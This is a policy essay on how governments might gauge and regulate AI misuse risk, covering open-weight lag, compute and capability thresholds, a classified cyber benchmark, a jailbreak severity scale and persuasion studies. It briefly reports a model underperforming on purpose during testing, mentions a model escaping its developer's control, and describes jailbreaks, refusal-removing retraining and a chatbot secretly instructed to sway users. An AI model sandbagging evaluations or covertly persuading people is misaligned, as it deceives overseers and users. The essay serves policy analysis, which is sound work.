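Even with the right baseline, a substitute is relevant only if the attacker could use it instead. Photoshop and an adapted image model can both produce a fake photograph, but doing it in Photoshop takes more practice than typing a few words into the model. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to overstate how easily attackers could use the substitutes.

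The skill needed to use a model can also fall after its release. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. An ordinary user may not know how to retrain a model to remove its refusals, but a professional team can do it once and post the result for ordinary users to download. A comparison of two models should therefore include what the public could do with each after experts have worked on it.

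A model that is cheaper to run may also be less capable. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost far less to run than two of Anthropic's closed models but didn't get as far. The cheaper model may be the better tool for a gang that sends attacks to thousands of small firms, but a spy agency trying to enter one well-defended ministry may not be able to use it in place of the closed ones.

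Reliability matters less when an attacker can try again. Suppose one model succeeds in 90% of attempts and another in 5%. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 45 attempts with the weaker model has about a 90% chance of at least one success, because 0.95^45 is roughly 0.1. The two models are nearly equivalent when an attempt costs a dollar and nobody is watching, but very different when each failure alerts a security team or takes three weeks of laboratory work.

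The comparison should also treat safeguards the same way on both sides. A hosted model that can write attack code but refuses isn't a ready substitute for one that complies, because an attacker would first have to find a jailbreak and avoid losing the account. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend measuring what a well-resourced group could get it to do by retraining it, not what it does as released. Comparing an open model with its refusals intact against a closed model with its safeguards off makes the open one look safer than it is.

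According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. A claim that "others already offer this" may well be true, but a regulator should ask for results from tests that gave each model the same tasks, budget and amount of human help.

### How long a capability stays scarce

The argument from substitutes gets stronger over time because other developers catch up. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed models on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated network attack.

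Seven months is a substantial gap when models improve this fast. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimated in February 2026, seven months is about one and a half doublings. The leading closed model could then handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the open one could. But the open model's users would still have every capability that had seemed alarming in closed models seven months earlier.

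Capabilities take longer to reach hardware that people have at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run open models matching the best models of six to 12 months earlier. That estimate is more than a year old and rests on general benchmarks, where small models may perform better than they do on long, messy jobs such as a network intrusion. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, estimates more roughly that a capability goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing a gaming chip in "only a couple of years". The largest open models still require substantial computing power and expertise, so a well-funded group can use a new capability well before a teenager with a laptop can.

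Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap is already too small for export controls on models to work. They point out that the day after the June order against Anthropic, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

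This is good evidence that ordinary customers have alternatives. It is weaker evidence that attackers do, because people choose a model for its price as well as its ability, and GLM-5.2 was still months behind at hacking. The order can't have caused Z.AI to build the model overnight, although it may have given the company a reason to advertise the model.

The lag depends partly on developers' choices. Z.AI released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages because of concerns about misuse. The company first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

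NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway" and recommended that officials measure it. The agency explained that restrictions on open weights work best before a capability appears in an open model, because the capability may be impossible to remove afterwards.

### Using the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses a more hopeful term, *adaptation buffer*, for the same interval between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to nearly everyone. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

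Toner distinguishes two possible aims of a control. A government might want to limit who can build the most advanced models of the day, which require enormous computing clusters that officials can find. Or it might want to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals indefinitely. The second aim gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing a given ability keeps falling.

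She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that real nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, those controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

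Toner suggests using the buffer to build defences instead. Governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. They could prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that restrictions become less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI, and that they also block good uses.

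Toner still supports limited controls that delay the spread of a capability, along with better forecasting, because both lengthen the buffer. But delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time. For example, suppose attackers will get a new hacking ability in seven months, and each month defenders fix 5% of the vulnerable systems that remain.

| | Time before attackers get the ability | Share of systems fixed by then |
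|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 months | 30% |
| A control that adds five months | 12 months | 46% |
| No control, but defenders work twice as fast | 7 months | 52% |
| A control that adds five months, but nobody fixes anything | 12 months | 0% |

The control is worth having in this example, but doubling the rate of repair does slightly more good without restricting anyone's access. A government could also do both, which would bring the share to 72%.

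A temporary control therefore makes most sense while a model is clearly ahead of anything attackers can get. It should leave defenders with access, since they are the ones who must use the delay. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 roughly fits this description, because selected defenders could look for flaws for two months before a similar model went on public sale. The June order fits it badly, because it shut out defenders along with everyone else for its first two weeks and, if Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could already get the disputed ability from other models.

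Such a control also needs an end date, or at least regular checks on whether a comparable model without effective safeguards has become available. Once attackers can use such a model, the control no longer delays them, but its drawbacks remain.

The buffer may still be too short. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window" in cybersecurity, a brief period in which AI may favour defenders, and calls for ambitious action while it lasts. Toner cautions that a new technique could, without warning, make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She is also pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years.

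Some defences take longer to build than others. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, although its customers may take months to install the update. Scientists have already spent many years trying to develop a universal flu vaccine, one of the measures Toner suggests. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

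## Criteria based on what a model can do

A government that wants to delay a model or warn hospitals about it needs some measure of what the model can do. The mass-market tests don't provide one, because they cover only how people buy and install a product. Lawmakers and developers have tried several measures of the model itself, and the easiest to apply is the amount of computing used to train it.

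### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while a model learns. Engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeek-V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

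Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

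American lawmakers have mostly set the line ten times higher. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports a threshold of 10^26 in an earlier federal rule, a pending federal bill and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. California's SB 53, which became law, uses the same threshold and counts later retraining as well as the original run. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. According to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced models, and all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

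Compute is easy to check because a developer has to book the chips, and so knows the figure before training starts. One Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. Outsiders can't see the running total, but a cluster of that size is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

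A compute threshold can cover a model that nobody can buy yet, or that its developer never intends to sell. It also applies equally to Fable and Mythos, since they are one model, whereas a test of consumer availability would distinguish them.

Training compute is much less closely tied to hazard than key length was. When American officials limited the key length of exported encryption, they were measuring almost exactly what worried them. Training compute measures how much computation a developer used, and two models can use the same amount even if one learns mainly from contracts and the other from attack code. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the best open-weight models in the world when it came out in December 2024, yet it falls below every threshold above.

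De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". She points out that developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, and that better methods gradually make the threshold less effective. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of hacking ability halves every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2026 could then be matched in 2029 with 5 × 10^24. The 2029 model would be just as good at hacking, but the EU's presumption would not apply to it because it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

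Thresholds based on training compute can also miss retraining. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining an open-weight model to stop it refusing harmful requests takes only a tiny fraction of that. The compute a model uses while working on a task doesn't count either, although GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours of work to get through the AI Security Institute's hardened network.

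Lawmakers who write a number into law also have to keep changing it. US officials repeatedly raised the computer speed limit in their export rules as ordinary computers exceeded it. With AI, regulators have reasons to move the threshold in both directions, and no single number can address both. More harmless chatbots cross 10^25 operations as training runs grow, which is a reason to raise it, but smaller models also become capable of serious harm as methods improve, which is a reason to lower it.

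These are good objections to using compute to judge how risky a model is, but weaker objections to using it to decide which models to examine, because testing a harmless model is fairly cheap. If a training run costs $100 million and a round of safety tests costs $1 million, the tests add 1% to the bill. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, so De Mooy wants regulators to combine compute with tests of dangerous abilities, checks for later changes to the model and a power to update the criteria.

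### Tests of dangerous abilities

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, defines a capability threshold as the point at which a specific ability "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". OpenAI's High and Critical levels are capability thresholds.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a model whose risk a regulator could identify by testing its capabilities but would miss by relying on availability. Anyone can subscribe to it, which would classify it as low risk, although OpenAI rates it Critical for hacking.

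The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes two common ways to measure a dangerous ability. One is relative assessment, in which testers compare a new model with an older one that the developer judged safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests, they infer that it is no riskier. This takes little effort, but it depends on the earlier judgement having been right. It also can't show that a new model is dangerous, since a higher score shows only that the earlier judgement no longer covers it.

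In a bottleneck assessment, experts decide what stops most people from causing the harm, and testers check whether the model removes that obstacle. If the experts think novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the testers focus on those skills. This gets closer to the actual harm, but the experts have to choose the right obstacle. Biologists and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Boston laboratory trial, so experts may also misjudge which step of a task is hardest.

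Someone has to decide how much ability is too much and what baseline to compare it with. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treated the choice of baseline as an open question. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that developers can find it hard to set and test thresholds for hacking. Some developers don't use numerical thresholds at all, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Without a number, a company can decide what its test results mean after seeing them.

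Even a precise threshold can fail if the model does worse in the test than it would for an attacker. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have refused some of the tasks. It could also underperform deliberately, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI's testers pushed it to. A high score therefore proves that a model has an ability, but a model with a low score may have it too.

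One sensible response is to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold whenever testers can't rule out that it has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. But testers can rule out less as models improve, so eventually nearly every leading model will be in the top category, and the category will no longer help officials choose between them.

Abilities that people discover late are a separate problem, because even a good initial test can miss them. A regulator who tested GPT-6 Astra only at its launch would have missed the AI Security Institute's results on the hardened network, which came out months later. Regulators can schedule new tests, and the developer of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards if the model does better on them. For an open-weight model, a late result mostly helps defenders prepare.

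Tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. If one model solves 39 of 40 tasks and another solves all 40, you can't tell from the scores whether the second is slightly better or could do things that the first couldn't attempt. A saturated test can still work for a threshold if a perfect score means that the model can do the dangerous thing, but the regulator can't use it to tell when a model reaches the next threshold up.

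Test designers have little time to build harder tests. Suppose the longest hacking tasks in a new test are four times as long as those today's models can handle. If the length models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, they will catch up in a little over nine months.

### A secret threshold

Officials have some reason to keep a test of dangerous abilities secret. If the questions were public, a developer could train its model to fail exactly those questions, and attackers could learn which abilities officials fear most.

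The main American example of capability-based criteria is classified. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the term to be defined during the classified process.

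The agencies also had to design a voluntary review. A developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

Earlier drafts of the order reportedly set a 90-day review period. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence to develop or release a model, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm adds that voluntary schemes tend to become an expected standard once most companies join.

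A classified test of ability has a clear advantage over a consumer exemption, because officials can assess a model before anyone has bought it. But this test covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. Foreign developers may also refuse to take part, since they would be handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Chinese companies, which make the leading open-weight models, are presumably among the least likely to volunteer.

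The unpublished threshold makes it harder for willing developers to comply. Wilson Sonsini notes that the government will share results with them only "as appropriate", that it has no deadline for responding, and that developers have little basis for challenging a decision. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, but argues that a developer should be able to predict before it finishes training whether its model will be covered. Export officials published key lengths and computer speeds for decades while keeping their own assessment methods classified.

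The White House has kept both the benchmark and the review framework secret. Defenders cite national security and say the framework is still changing, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

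Chilson seems right to distinguish between test questions and a description of the ability being tested, since only publishing the questions could ruin the test. OpenAI publishes its definition of a Critical model, and no attacker learns anything useful from it. The NSA could likewise publish a definition of a covered model.

The exemption for open-weight models is odder, because a review meant to identify dangerous abilities leaves out some models based on how their developers release them. Mitchell reported that on 4 August, officials told executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that the framework exempted open-weight models for now, and that they were considering whether to include them.

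The exemption seems backwards because examining a model before release is most valuable when nobody can withdraw it afterwards, as with open weights.

There are still arguments for the exemption. The order can't compel foreign developers, so including open models might burden American ones without slowing the Chinese models that compete with them. Open models also trail the best closed ones, so they may fall short of the threshold for now. But if the NSA set the threshold at the level of the best closed models of June 2026, and open models are four to seven months behind at hacking, they would reach it between October 2026 and January 2027.

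The order also didn't change export controls. Wilson Sonsini observed that a covered model would be "a strong candidate for regulation under U.S. export controls". Such controls can stop a release in practice, even though section 3(c) disclaims any licensing of releases. Ten days after the signing, well before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. A classified benchmark probably wouldn't have settled that dispute, because both sides agreed that the underlying model was very good at hacking and disagreed about how much of that ability the bypass had exposed.

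### How serious is a jailbreak?

Two weeks after the order against Fable 5, the severity of the bypass was still in dispute, according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank. There was no agreed way to measure it. Gleave describes a similar problem for outside testers in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, developers listen, but they dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

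When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic proposed a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic's scale has four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Low if | High if |
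|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
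| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic explained how the scores combine in a fuller draft, published soon after Fable 5 came back. Reviewers add them up to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for instance if no fix is possible soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0.

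Two invented jailbreaks illustrate this. The first gets a model to point out a common kind of flaw in a short program, which several free scanners can also find. It works every time, and somebody has posted it on a forum. The second gets a model to produce working, expert-quality attacks on most systems the user names. It works on the second try, but only one tester knows about it, and she has reported it privately.

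| | Minor jailbreak | Serious jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free tools do the same | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0, while the tester keeps it secret |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3, and CJS-4 if somebody posts it online |

The minor jailbreak gets the lowest rating, although it is public and takes no effort, because the first score depends on whether widely available tools already offer the same ability. The number of people who use the jailbroken model doesn't affect the score. Using availability to estimate marginal risk in this way is much better than treating a product as safe because it is on sale.

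A capability's rating can change over time, though, because it depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have been rated serious, since the example assumes that no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero.

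That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak. As a guide to the overall danger from AI, it has the same weakness as any moving baseline. It is also more lenient than California's SB 53 because it includes rivals' models in the baseline.

The rating also depends heavily on whether the capability gain is scored as zero or one, because the other three scores count only if the gain is above zero. With a gain of one, a public, effortless jailbreak that works on many tasks could quickly reach a high rating. The scale would therefore have been poorly suited to the dispute that prompted it. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, so the capability gain was zero and the rating would have been CJS-0. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, was worried that the same gap might expose much more. Breadth is the score closest to his concern,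 but reviewers would have stopped before scoring it. They could still have used their discretion to raise the level, but the rating would then have depended on judgement again.

Anthropic applies the same yardstick to Fable 5's safeguards. It sorts hacking requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, which the classifiers should always block;
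- high-risk uses that security professionals also need, such as developing exploits, which they should block until Anthropic can better identify who is asking;
- low-risk uses, which they often allow;
- benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, which they should allow.

Anthropic classes a search for software flaws as low risk if other widely available models could easily find the same flaws, and as high risk otherwise. It reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws that anyone could easily find. As rival models improve, Fable 5 may therefore do more for its subscribers without becoming more dangerous relative to those models. This depends on Anthropic keeping an accurate and current list of what other models can do.

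In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Developers may well accept a scale from their industry body more readily than one from a competitor. Governments have less reason to be reassured, because the companies whose safeguards have failed would still be writing the scale.

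### Triggers in the congressional bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI that members of Congress had by December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A model's popularity with consumers would not protect it under any of them. They differ mainly in what would trigger the process.

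| Proposal | Main trigger | Who would test | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluation; the July version scaled duties to the developer's size | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Any planned release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
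| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; discussion draft) | Any planned use of a model, inside or outside the company | Government evaluators based at the company | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

The original FRONTIER Act imposed heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has since revised it. Size is easy to verify, and using it spares small companies duties they might not be able to meet. But size, like compute, is a poor guide to hazard because a small company can download a powerful model and retrain it cheaply.

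MONITOR comes closest to a traditional licence. Every advanced model would need approval before release, so officials would not have to wait for evidence of danger. This would catch a hazardous model that its developer had misjudged, but it would also delay harmless models.

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest trigger. A company can do harm with a model it never sells, for example if the model escapes its control during internal research, and no test based on consumer availability could detect that. The draft would also let the government impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Compute is one of those inputs, so it could return as something regulators limit directly.

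All three bills need someone to decide what "dangerous" means in practice. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal, would have federal science, security and health agencies set common hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modeled on how the government already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

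The laboratory comparison is useful because biologists don't treat a common virus as harmless. Seasonal flu infects millions of people every year, yet laboratories handle it under the second of four biosafety levels. The comparison is limited because a flu sample stays much the same in a freezer, while people can connect an AI model to new tools or find abilities nobody had tested for. Officials would therefore have to keep reclassifying the same model.

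They would also have to start soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 14-fold in those 18 months.

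## Criteria based on who can reach a model and whether access can be withdrawn

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would score the same on any test of their underlying model, yet Anthropic sold one to the public and gave the other to a small group of vetted defenders. A regulator who wants to treat them differently has to consider distribution as well as ability. Export rules already do this by relaxing controls on products that anyone can buy, while several newer laws add duties as a product gains users.

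### Laws under which popularity adds duties

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by reach. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to areas such as public health and security.

*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can enter this category by crossing the act's threshold for training compute or through designation by the European Commission. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission should consider before designating a model, including its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered end users. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once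 at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model.

Ten thousand is low for a market with tens of millions of businesses. It also contrasts oddly with the export rules on encryption, where a wide range of customers helps a product qualify for lighter treatment. A company could use its sales figures to win mass-market status for its app, and the Commission could then cite the same figures as a reason to regulate the model behind the app.

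Some harms depend on how many people use a model, even a mediocre one. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a way to measure reach and give bias as an example of such a harm. Suppose a model unfairly marks down job applicants who have taken a career break. An applicant can try elsewhere if only one employer uses it, but may get 10,000 rejections for the same bad reason if 10,000 employers do. It is less clear that the Commission could designate a weak but popular model on this ground alone, because the act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

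Counting registered users works badly for open-weight models, since people can download and copy the weights without registering. The act covers these models in another way. Smith and colleagues note that it excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses a systemic risk. US export rules, by contrast, don't apply to models whose weights have been published.

Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on these models by fining developers or ordering them to withdraw a model, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

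The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, relies on user numbers more directly. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to children, users' mental health, elections and public security. The Commission designated Roblox, a games platform, on the same day, so the threshold doesn't measure dangerous ability.

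It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, more than three times the threshold, but that ordinary conversations don't necessarily involve a search. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the narrower view that the designation covers what ChatGPT retrieves but not what it says in conversation. Although the designation is based on the number of users, this reading would exclude much of what they do with ChatGPT.

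The threshold also applies to each service, not to the model it uses. If ten companies built apps on the same model and each had ten million European users, the model could reach 100 million people without any app meeting the threshold. Annex XIII's count of business users suits that case better.

In China, offering a generative AI service to the public is enough to trigger a review. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it launches. Companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025, and their products must display the filing numbers. The 2023 rules don't cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a bank can build a chatbot for its own staff without filing, but must file before offering one to its customers.

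Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as evidence that an industry can move fast even when models are reviewed before launch. The number of filings supports them, though it doesn't show how thorough the reviews were. The Chinese rules also single out services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and part of their purpose is censorship. Passing review shows that officials are satisfied with what a model will say, which is weak evidence about whether it can break into a power company's network.

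These laws contradict export control less than they first appear to, and both can be right about the same product. Export officials mostly ask whether a control would work. The European and Chinese regulators mostly worry about what a service does to its own users, and a service with more users could affect more people.

### Reach and persuasion

Persuasion is a useful test of whether reach matters, because a chatbot could do serious political harm by slightly changing many people's views while doing little harm to any one user. Researchers have measured both how persuasive models are and how often they get the chance to persuade.

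*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI moved opinion by about 13 points out of 100 compared with the control. Randomly chosen members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, and winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3, even though they had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close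 it.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. This suggests that a developer who doesn't care about accuracy would lose little persuasiveness.

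In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment there was no detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and that few people would hold one unpaid. They suggest that for mass persuasion, exposure can matter more than persuasiveness.

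*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But a survey experiment guarantees that the persuasive conversation takes place, and outside one it may not.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that guarantee. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone version, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified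 chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument (0.034). On whether to support payments of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 21 people in every 100, while the covert campaign shifted about one (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and may have shifted nobody.

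One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely. The covert arguments also had little effect on the people they did reach. Velez and colleagues estimate that they moved those people by only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

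The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily sway an electorate by quietly editing its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a company that also trained its model to persuade, because the researchers didn't test that.

A small effect on each user can change many minds if a model is widely used. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 1% of them have an openly persuasive conversation about a referendum. If 21% of that group change their minds, that is 210,000 people. If covert remarks reach all 100 million users and change the minds of 1%, that is a million people. The real figure would be lower, because many users would already agree with the developer and some of the effect would fade before the vote, and it could be zero. Laws based on user numbers measure only how many people use a model, but a regulator also needs to know, at least, how many of them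 are exposed to persuasion and how much it changes their views.

The duties in those laws suit persuasion better than the thresholds do. The DSA requires independent audits of very large services and lets approved researchers request data. A chatbot persuades through the text it produces, so auditors who send it the same questions every week might catch a change in its politics. By contrast, someone may get attack code from a model in one private conversation, which an audit of typical answers would probably miss.

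### What a developer can do after release

The harm attackers can do with a model depends heavily on whether the developer can still act after discovering a problem. Suppose criminals use a model to carry out two successful attacks a month, and nobody notices for three months. If the model is hosted, the developer can then block the technique after six attacks. If it is open-weight, the attacks continue until defenders fix the underlying weakness, which means 48 attacks if the fix comes two years after the attacks began.

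A developer can withdraw access by closing one account, blocking one kind of request for everyone, or switching off the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A regulator should care about the narrower options as much as a full shutdown, because a developer that can only switch everything off will hesitate to do it. Withdrawal also depends on keeping the weights secret, because someone who steals them will still have the model even if the developer closes every account.

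If governments often cut off access to AI models, fewer people may rely on models that can be cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, report that after the June order the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of "the risk of export controls", and Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on the Chinese model Qwen. An advertisement doesn't show that many customers switched, but a hospital that has lost a tool overnight has a good reason to prefer a model that nobody, including a regulator, can withdraw.

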